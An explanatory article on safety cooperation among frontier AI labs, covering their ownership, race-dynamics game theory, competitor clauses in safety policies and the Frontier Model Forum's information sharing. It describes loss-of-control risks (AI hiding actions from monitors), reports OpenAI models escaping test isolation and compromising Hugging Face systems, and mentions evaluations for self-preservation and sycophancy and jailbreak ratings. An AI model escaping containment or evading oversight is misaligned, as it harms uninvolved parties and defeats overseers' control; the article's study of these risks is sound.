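# Cooperation between frontier AI labs on safety and government engagement

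## The companies and the kinds of cooperation between them

On 15 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, told a briefing in Washington that OpenAI had been working on AI safety with its competitors Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver (a government assurance that it will not prosecute a given kind of cooperation between competitors) and cited the airline industry as a precedent, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

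All three are frontier labs, companies that build frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. People dispute who should decide which models qualify, and how. Frontier labs compete for customers, researchers, computing power and investors, but they also work together on some safety questions and in some dealings with governments. "Cooperation" can mean anything from sharing a research finding to slowing the whole industry down, and people who argue about it often mean different things by it.

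### Who the companies are

Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no shareholders of its own. Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, pays for the lab's research and computers, and Alphabet's management decides who runs it. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, announced a change in the lab's leadership on 5 August 2026 in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026) reported that Hassabis, until then the lab's chief executive, became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the lab as a senior vice president. The restructuring followed model delays and several prominent departures, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Hassabis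 remains the lab's best-known voice on safety.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, which must advance a stated mission and consider people other than its shareholders. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every member of the company's board and can replace them at any time. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. A committee of the Foundation oversees safety and security across the organisation. The Foundation is less separate from the company than this structure suggests, because under the original arrangement every Foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's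 board. The Foundation also has a large financial stake in the company. A tax filing valued its shares and rights to further shares at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

OpenAI has relied on very large private investments for cash. In March 2026 it reported a $122 billion fundraising round that would value it at $852 billion, and by late May it had cleared a major hurdle towards a stock-market listing (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

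Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offering raised about $93.5 billion before costs, nearly all of it for the company. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, with an unusual division of power. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can generally elect a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes both arrangements. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the Trust will act as a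 strong check on safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

Some of the rivals also own shares in others. Before settling the final size and price of its share sale, Anthropic projected in a filing that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, generally without voting rights. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud providers' marketplaces. *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Google competes with Anthropic, profits when Anthropic does well, and talks to it about safety. Microsoft owns shares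 in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Several other companies are also relevant, though Lehane's disclosure did not name them. Elon Musk's xAI merged into his space company SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) noted. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon build large models of their own and fund them from established businesses, as Alphabet does.

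Until Anthropic listed in November, Google DeepMind differed from its two main rivals in belonging to a listed company. It still differs in who can commit the lab and in its other sources of revenue. A promise by Google DeepMind to hold back a model is in effect a promise by Alphabet, a conventional corporation that must weigh it against its other businesses, such as search and cloud computing. But Alphabet can afford a delay, since its advertising revenue would continue if a Gemini model shipped three months late. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on AI for almost all their revenue, so the same delay would hurt them more. Their legal form gives their directors more room to accept the loss for the sake of the mission, but does not oblige them to, because directors who must balance profit against other interests still decide how much weight each gets.

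### The risks they say they share

The companies publicly justify working together by citing two kinds of danger. The first is misuse, in which someone uses a capable model to cause harm. A model that is good at programming can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them, so an attacker needs less skill, time and money to break into a hospital or a power company. A model that knows a lot of biology could help someone without much training obtain, grow or spread a dangerous pathogen. Security engineers and vaccine researchers use the same knowledge for legitimate work, so a lab cannot remove it without making the model worse for them.

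Loss of control is a different problem because it doesn't require a malicious user. An AI system might pursue something its developers did not intend, and they might be unable to correct it or shut it down. For instance, it might hide its actions from the people who monitor it or gain access to computers it was not supposed to reach. Even a system with no feelings or hatred could do this if training gave it the wrong goal, or the right goal with no regard for limits, and it was capable enough to get around its overseers.

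The labs share these dangers because a user refused by one company's model can try another's, and a serious accident at one lab would bring public anger and regulation on all of them. A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, addresses a similar list and would let AI companies share certain information without breaking antitrust law. According to Claims Journal, it covers loss of control, cyber threats, biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Data extraction threatens the companies' own position more than it endangers the public, even when it is grouped with the other three under safety.

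### Five forms of cooperation

The forms below run roughly from the least demanding to the most.

Sharing information means that one company tells others something it has learned, such as a new way to get round a model's safeguards or a better test for a dangerous ability. The company chooses what to share and keeps its models and plans to itself. The usual example is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body founded in 2023. Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, describes its job as coordinating best practices and sharing research on frontier AI safety.

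Testing one another's models is a more demanding form of cooperation, because a competitor looks for faults and has a commercial interest in finding them. In a cross-lab evaluation, one lab tests a rival's model for unsafe behaviour with the rival's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025 and released the results. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation and willingness to support human misuse, among other things. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that the tests found flaws in both companies' models. The models were already publicly available, which limited each company's exposure, and giving a rival access to an unreleased model would be a much larger concession.

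Companies that adopt common standards agree to follow the same rules on which abilities to test for before release, which results count as dangerous, and which safeguards those results require. At present, a lab typically makes these decisions under its own safety framework, a set of published rules that it can change at will. Under a common standard, it gives up some of that freedom, and someone else may judge whether it has complied. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body to set such standards, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

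Joint pacing affects the companies' core business, because it means agreeing to limit how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this kind of restraint in an essay of 12 September 2026, saying that researchers need time to understand the threats from the most advanced systems. As Mowshowitz reads the share-sale filing, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators (outside examiners who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's) whatever its rivals do, but the rest of the programme has to cover the whole industry.

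Companies approach governments jointly when they bring one position to lawmakers or officials, or make them promises as a group. In a mild example, the Forum's founders said in 2023 that they would consult governments about its design and about ways to collaborate. Lehane's visit to Washington in September 2026 was not a joint approach, because he described one company's preferences. He said OpenAI supported a proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and was open to a Senate plan.

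Joint engagement with government comes last because it can lead to a law, and a company cannot withdraw from a law it helped its rivals obtain the way it can leave an industry body or stop sharing test results. The ranking is loose, though, because signing a joint letter to a minister requires almost nothing of a company, far less than letting a competitor examine its model.

### Parallel action, collusion and compliance

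In all five forms of cooperation, what one company does depends on some understanding with another. In parallel action, each company does the same thing independently. For example, three labs might read the same paper about biological risks and each add a filter to its models. The models become safer, but the labs haven't cooperated, and any of them can later remove its filter without breaking an understanding with the others. Parallel action can do as much good as cooperation while it lasts, but it gives a lab no reason to expect that its rivals will keep their filters once they annoy paying customers.

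Collusion is an understanding between companies that harms their customers, such as an agreement to fix prices, divide up the market, or hold back a better product so that none of them has to match it. From outside, a pact to slow down for safety can look much like a pact to avoid the expense of competing, since in both, rivals agree to offer less than they could. Roughly, the difference is whether the restraint prevents a public harm greater than what customers lose, though the legal test is stricter. Information-sharing is easier to defend than joint pacing because customers lose little when one lab warns another about an attack. As Claims Journal describes it, the Banks–Schiff carve-out covers information-sharing but doesn't mention agreements on speed.

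Compliance also produces similar conduct, because each firm obeys the same law. According to OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, California's frontier AI law established a disclosure framework, New York's took a similar approach, and Illinois's added independent verification of key disclosures. Two labs that publish comparable safety documents because California requires it are not cooperating. They would be cooperating if they had lobbied for the law together or agreed with each other to disclose more than it requires.

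Outsiders may lack the facts needed to place even a simple case in one of these categories. For example, Lab A might announce that it will verify the identity of anyone who asks its models for detailed help with dangerous viruses, and Lab B might say publicly the next day that it will do the same.

If Lab B decided independently, this is parallel action, even if its announcement sounds friendly, because Lab B has made a promise to the public but not to Lab A. If Lab A had said it would introduce the check only if its main rivals did too, Lab B's statement would accept that offer. Each company's conduct would then depend on the other's, and they would be cooperating even if their staff had never met. They would also be cooperating if they had agreed in a private call beforehand what each would announce. If a statute already required identity checks, both labs would just be complying with the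 law and claiming credit for it. If the labs instead announced higher prices, supposedly to pay for safety testing, the same pair of public statements would look like an attempt to collude publicly. A six-month delay to a new model falls somewhere between the identity check and the price rise, and is much harder to judge than either.

The events of September 2026 came close to this case. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Musk both endorsed Amodei's essay calling for restraint soon after he published it. Their endorsements did not commit them to a limit or a date, so they appeared to fall short of a promise to match. But three days after the essay, Lehane disclosed that OpenAI had already been in contact with Anthropic and Google for weeks. He did not name Musk's company, and Musk's endorsement can easily be read as a personal opinion. Altman's is harder to classify because the public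 could not see what the companies had said to each other beforehand.

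## Why rivals would cooperate and why they hold back

Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September 2026 that Altman had talked at an all-hands meeting about coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival labs, and that consensus might be difficult to reach. Altman endorsed Amodei's call for restraint shortly after the meeting. The race argument is the usual explanation of why a lab would want its rivals to pause with it. Its premises are that faster labs win customers, that taking care slows a lab down, and that an accident harms everyone.

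### The race argument

The first company to offer a new ability can win users who then find switching inconvenient, and it can secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield listed these advantages in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. The argument only requires first place to be worth more than second.

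In August 2026, OpenAI said that its new monitoring of its most capable models, which checks every token (a fragment of text that a model reads or writes), adds about 20% to the computing power required, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause. Monitoring uses computing power that could otherwise serve customers, and by September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT plan.

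The breach in Constantin's title illustrates the remaining premise. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal tests of hacking ability and compromised systems at Hugging Face. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had no part in the tests. Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality, and companies tend to spend too little on preventing it because it falls on someone else.

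Together the premises produce what Askell and colleagues call a collective action problem. Every lab would be better off if all of them were careful, but each expects to do better by being less careful. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety in the same way. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulators, courts and customers, who penalize drug companies for their failures, and argue that these pressures are weaker in AI.

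### A worked example

Suppose two labs are racing for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one is fast, it has an 80% chance. The risk of disaster is zero if both are careful, 15% if one is fast and 20% if both are. Each lab loses L in a disaster, whichever lab caused it. For simplicity, the winner keeps the prize even after a disaster.

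A lab's expected payoff is 100 times its chance of winning, minus L times the chance of disaster. Against a careful rival, a careful lab gets 50 and a fast one gets 80 − 0.15L. Against a fast rival, a careful lab gets 20 − 0.15L and a fast one gets 50 − 0.20L.

| A lab's own choice, and its rival's | L = 100 | L = 300 | L = 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, rival careful | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fast, rival careful | 65 | 35 | −25 |
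| Careful, rival fast | 5 | −25 | −85 |
| Fast, rival fast | 30 | −10 | −90 |

With L at 100, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab does better by being fast, whether its rival is careful (65 against 50) or fast (30 against 5), so both are fast and get 30 each, when they could have had 50 each by being careful. A bare promise to be careful does not change this, and neither does trust, because a lab that is certain its rival will be careful still gains 15 by being fast. The labs need a penalty for being fast. An expected penalty above 15 removes the gain from cheating a careful rival, and one above 25 makes care the better choice even against a fast rival. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty for each one caught has to be twice as large.

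With L at 300, the labs are in an assurance game, where each does best by matching the other. If its rival is careful, a lab gets 50 from being careful and 35 from being fast. If its rival is fast, it gets −25 from being careful and −10 from being fast. Promises can now work, since neither lab wants to break one as long as it believes the other will keep its own. If a lab thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, being careful is worth 75p − 25 and being fast is worth 45p − 10, so being careful is better when p is above one half. Verification here reassures the labs, and a false rumour can do as much damage as actual cheating. Two labs that would both have kept their word will both go fast if each thinks the other has only a 40% chance of being careful.

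With L at 700, care is the best choice whatever the rival does, so neither lab needs promises, trust or an inspector to choose it. Care is only slightly better than speed against a fast rival, though (−85 versus −90), because a second fast lab adds just 5 percentage points to the risk the first has already created. A careful lab still fares badly against a fast one, so it has good reason to warn its rival or give away its safety methods.

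The structure of the game changes at L = 200 and again at L = 600. Between those values, the trust a lab needs before being careful is its better choice is 300/L − ½, which is 70% when L is 250 and 25% when L is 400.

Because L is always multiplied by a probability, a lab that thinks disaster half as likely as its rival does will treat an L of 300 as if it were 150, and will see a prisoner's dilemma where its rival sees an assurance game. A scientific disagreement about risk can undermine an agreement even between labs that are equally decent and equally afraid of disaster. Because L counts only the labs' own losses, a disaster that mainly hurts bystanders may leave L low unless courts or regulators make the labs pay for it.

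### What the teams know about each other

The example allows only two levels of care and two equally skilled labs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) drops both restrictions. In its model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

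A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e (enmity) is how much a team minds losing. When µ is high, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth se. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ reaches en.

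The risk of disaster rises when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, maximum enmity (e = 1) and µ = 2, the formulas give a risk of zero if the teams know nothing, 33% if each knows its own capability, and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak.

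As an exception, teams that know each other's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own when enmity is low and skill counts for little. With two teams, and both enmity (e) and the importance of skill (µ) at 0.5, the risk is 67% if the teams know each other's capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's.

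In the model, lower enmity (e) always reduces the risk of disaster. When capabilities are public and µ = 2, reducing e from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 42% to 23%. Adding teams usually raises the risk. When e is 1 and teams know nothing about capabilities, the risk is zero with two teams and 60% with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour mergers, joint projects and shared aims.

The result about information complicates the case for openness between labs. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed common safety thresholds. It had also published a history of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, to help establish a common yardstick of progress, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Labs need such a yardstick to agree on a capability threshold, but a rival can use the same figures to see exactly how close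 it is to OpenAI. Secrecy, however, gets in the way of building trust, as Armstrong and colleagues note. A lab could try to disclose its safeguards while keeping its progress secret, but the safeguards a model needs depend on what the model can do, so disclosing them reveals some of that progress.

### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues ask what would move companies from a bad outcome to a good one. They start from the same kind of payoff table. Write a for a lab's payoff when both are careful, b when it is careful alone, c when it is fast alone and d when both are fast. With p as the chance that the rival is careful, care pays when

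p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

Each of their five factors changes one term:

- *High trust* raises p.
- *Shared upside* raises a, the value of cooperating together.
- *Low exposure* raises b, so that a lab loses less if it is careful and its rival is not.
- *Low advantage* lowers c, the reward for exploiting a careful rival.
- *Shared downside* lowers d, so that a race looks worse to everyone in it.

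Modest changes can matter a lot. In the worked example with L at 300, suppose some large customers buy only from labs with audited safeguards, which improves a lone careful lab's position from −25 to −15. The trust a lab needs then drops from 50% to 25%. Liability for accidents mostly affects c and d.

The factors also affect one another. A lab that shows it trusts a rival gives the rival reason to trust it back, and open suspicion spreads in the same way. Close competitors find cooperation harder because a small cut in safety can change who is ahead. To address this problem, OpenAI promised in 2018 to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did.

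The paper recommends correcting mistaken beliefs about how far the companies' interests conflict, working together on shared research problems, opening development to more oversight, and rewarding companies that meet higher standards. It is cautious about industry bodies. The American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, possibly because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose real sanctions.

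### Objections to the race model

Askell and colleagues use the model but concede a strong objection to it, that being first may not be much of an advantage in AI. A company that arrives later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for the rules to settle, and in many industries later entrants have done better. If that holds for AI, the model's premise about speed is weak and labs face much less pressure to rush.

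They also point out that AI development may have no finishing line. Labs that compete repeatedly can punish each other for cheating. Suppose two labs play the prisoner's dilemma above repeatedly, and each threatens to be fast for ever once the other cheats. A lab that cheats gains 15 now and loses 20 in every later round, so both can stay careful if each values the next round at 43% or more of the present one. The threat only works if a lab notices the other's cheating, and it fails if progress is so rapid that one round decides everything.

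The word "cheating" is too simple, because companies can be more or less careful, may neglect safety without realising it, and may honestly disagree about what they agreed to. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A rival could not easily have told this apart from a deliberate decision to save money.

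Labs' incentives also depend on who suffers in a disaster. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds in which safe developers bear an extra cost and move more slowly, and the risk falls only on developers who skip the precautions. In the worked example, if L is 300 and a disaster hurts only fast labs, a lab gets 50 from being careful and 35 from being fast when its rival is careful. When its rival is fast, it gets 20 from being careful and −10 from being fast. Care is then the better choice whatever its rival does, so this is no longer an assurance game. This is a strong argument for liability law, at least for accidents small enough that the company responsible survives to pay.

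Theoretical work on larger disasters has become more pessimistic. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts from a standard result about investment, that a company facing a costly, irreversible mistake should wait. But waiting loses its value when coming second means a large loss, and in this model the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. That contradicts the worked example, where a big enough L makes everyone careful. But the example assumes that a lab that holds back against a fast rival cuts the risk from 20% to 15%. If holding back made no difference to the risk, L would cancel out of the comparison, and the lab would go fast to gain 30 points of prize, even with L in the millions. So a good deal depends on whether one lab's restraint makes the world safer when others carry on, and on whether its leaders believe that it does.

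Another complaint is that the model treats competition as the problem and companies as seeking only profit. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in an OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Askell and colleagues accept that employees and investors care about more than money. They assume a pure profit motive to study a bad case, and warn that treating companies as if they care only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

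### Clauses about competitors

The labs' own documents are better evidence of how they see their position than any model is. The "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (version dated 15 April 2025), covers the case where a rival develops or releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in the same area. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

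OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), put it more briefly: "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this line. The conditions restrain OpenAI, but they tie its minimum safeguards to those of the least careful rival, so if that rival weakens its safeguards, OpenAI may follow. The test of overall risk is also easier to pass than it looks, because once one company has released a dangerous model, each further release adds less danger than the first. Several labs could therefore pass the test one after another and together weaken their safeguards a great deal.

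OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. It was still using the existing version on 1 September, when it rated its Astra model's hacking ability "Critical", the higher of the framework's two danger levels, in *Path to Astra*.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic reasoned in the policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors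 are blazing ahead".

The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic kept the appendix in version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, which was the fifth version in under five months. Each revision may have been an improvement, but such frequent changes make the policy hard for rivals to rely on, because a lab deciding whether to be careful needs some idea of what its rivals will do next year.

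When Semafor covered Anthropic's change, it reported that Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, had recently voiced similar concerns and suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

These statements fit the assurance game best, because a lab that believed it was in the L = 700 case would have no reason to include a clause about competitors. But a lab in a prisoner's dilemma could write the same words, since "we will be careful if they are" is also a respectable excuse for going fast. Anthropic also argues that a careful lab that falls behind can no longer do useful safety research, so losing hurts the public as well as the company. In Armstrong's model, a lab that sincerely believes this about itself and doubts its rivals has a higher e and takes more risks to win.

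### Practical obstacles

Even labs that want to cooperate have trouble checking whether the others are keeping their commitments. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not what it is training inside a private data centre. In August 2026 they could not even establish whether a safety team at OpenAI still existed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July, but OpenAI replied that the team remained. An inspector would need to know how much computing power a lab uses, what its unreleased models can do and how it trained them, which are the trade secrets a competitor would most like to have. A trusted outsider could inspect each lab and tell the others only whether it had complied, but someone would still have to define compliance. OpenAI's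 November proposal did not specify the first threshold or the evidence a lab would need to pass it.

Free riding is a separate difficulty. A company can benefit from other labs' safety work without contributing. It can read their published research, benefit from the public calm that their caution creates, and take the customers they lose while they wait. An agreement between two labs also does nothing about the risk that a third creates. If the outsider is fast, the members bear the burden of their own caution and remain exposed to its accidents. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon learn how hard it is to bring all the frontier developers into an agreement. In the same policy paper that describes the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asks governments to "shift incentives" and to help with monitoring and coordination. Unlike an industry body, governments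 can compel a company that declines to join. They can also reduce the legal risk that rivals face in even discussing restraint.

Investors have reasons to want both speed and caution. Shareholders see the cost of a delay at once, but the accidents it prevents don't appear in any company's accounts. Anthropic has faced this pressure daily since its November listing, and OpenAI would face it too if it went public. However, an investor with money in both labs should prefer that both be careful. In the worked example with L at 100, the two payoffs add up to 100 if both labs are careful, 70 if one is fast and 60 if both are. Microsoft, which holds shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, is roughly in this position, though it controls neither. A listing may also make promises somewhat easier to believe, since a public company that announces a pause and secretly carries on risks being sued for misleading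 its shareholders.

Chinese developers would be the hardest outsiders for American labs to bring in. A private agreement in California does not bind them, and American inspectors can't enter their data centres. Askell and colleagues warned that even a national law might push AI companies abroad and leave countries competing to have the loosest rules. Some people conclude that the United States should try to build AGI first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines this position as making speed the main aim of a country's AI policy, which means avoiding rules that slow its own labs and trying to slow everyone else's. The paper rejects racing on grounds of national self-interest, which supporters of racing also appeal to. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning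 AI far more capable than people. If governments see the losses from disaster as large enough, they are closer to the L = 700 case than to a prisoner's dilemma.

How much Chinese competition limits cooperation among American labs depends on how far ahead the American labs are. In the version of Armstrong's model where everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, the enmity between teams. With e at 1, a lead of 0.8 allows a safety level of 0.8, while a lead of 0.2 allows only 0.2. If the leading American labs acted as one team, they could give up as much as their whole lead over China to be more careful, but giving up more would let China overtake them.

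## Sharing information and research

The American labs will keep their lead over Chinese developers for longer if those developers can't copy their models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information about copying attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body they also use to share safety warnings.

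### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the Forum. It still had only these six members in June 2026, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), a statement by the Forum's executive director to a House of Representatives committee. Musk's xAI was not a member.

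To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record on safety, and intends to contribute. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) sets out these criteria and lists a board with one person from each member company. Four of the six directors had jobs in policy or global affairs. Such a board is well placed to talk to governments but less able to change how a lab trains its models.

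The Forum is small. Its tax filing for July 2023 to June 2024, reproduced on the website Siviq, lists one employee, though the Forum had begun hiring beyond its executive director in March 2024. The filing shows $2 million in membership dues and about $1.03 million in spending. Roughly a fifth of the spending, $202,000, went on legal fees, which is consistent with members needing advice on what they may tell each other. Revenue rose to $3 million the following year. Assuming equal dues, both totals work out at $500,000 per member, with four founders in the first year and six members in the second.

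In October 2023, the founders also set up the AI Safety Fund with philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, to pay for independent research. The annual report gives the fund's size as $12 million, while the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives it only as more than $10 million. A first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and a second gave just over $5.2 million to 11. If the total is $12 million, at most $2.8 million is left before administrative costs. The Forum intends to spend the remainder on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

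The fund asked for proposals for its second round in late 2024 and received more than 100, but the Frontier Model Forum did not name the winners until 11 December 2025, in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. In the meantime, the Meridian Institute, which had administered the fund, announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum, which is the companies' own industry body, now decides who receives the fund's money to study their models.

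A grant helped the biosecurity group SecureBio develop the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions with photographs and microscope images. It measures whether a model can help someone fix problems in laboratory work on viruses. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported results on SecureBio's virology questions when releasing models. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. At the end of 2025, these were still awaiting a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous. The second round of grants paid for, among other projects, work on detecting AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims.

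The Forum also publishes guidance, including four technical reports on putting a safety framework into practice. They cover how to test for dangerous abilities, define risks and set thresholds, choose safeguards, and use outside assessors. A shorter paper from March 2025 sorts the results of biological tests into those a lab should publish, show only to trusted experts, or keep private. Another, from May 2025, describes an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. These documents give labs a common vocabulary, but each company decides whether and how to use them.

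A more recent example is the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which offers a way to score jailbreaks that could help hackers. Jailbreaks are techniques that get a model to provide help its safeguards are meant to block. Assessors consider how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to use and discover. A company can then fix the most dangerous jailbreaks first. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings. Representatives of five members praised the framework in the announcement, which included no statement from Meta.

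### How the information-sharing agreement works

On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats to frontier AI. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year defining what it would cover and what legal protection they needed. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

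- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that let someone get round a model's safeguards or make it misbehave, such as a jailbreak or corrupted training data.
- *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who is responsible and how they operate.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example in developing biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting without human control.

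Suppose researchers at one member company find a jailbreak that makes their model explain how to produce a dangerous pathogen. Sharing is voluntary, so the company first decides whether to tell anyone. If it does, it sends the details only to other members, through a private channel under the Forum's confidentiality rules. Those companies can then try the technique on their own models and block it before criminals discover it.

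Governments, academics and companies outside the Forum do not receive the warning through this channel. A lab can brief officials separately, and many have voluntary arrangements to do so with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The Forum designed its channel to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, so members presumably keep their training methods, product plans and prices to themselves. A commenter in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, pointed out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders don't know whether or how the Forum enforces it. The commenter also saw an advantage in privacy, since a lab's lawyers and press officers might let it show rivals research that they would not let it publish.

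Before the agreement, the Forum had tested the idea by alerting researchers at other companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic had found and to OpenAI's reports on malicious users. Anthropic and OpenAI published these findings anyway, so sharing them revealed little extra.

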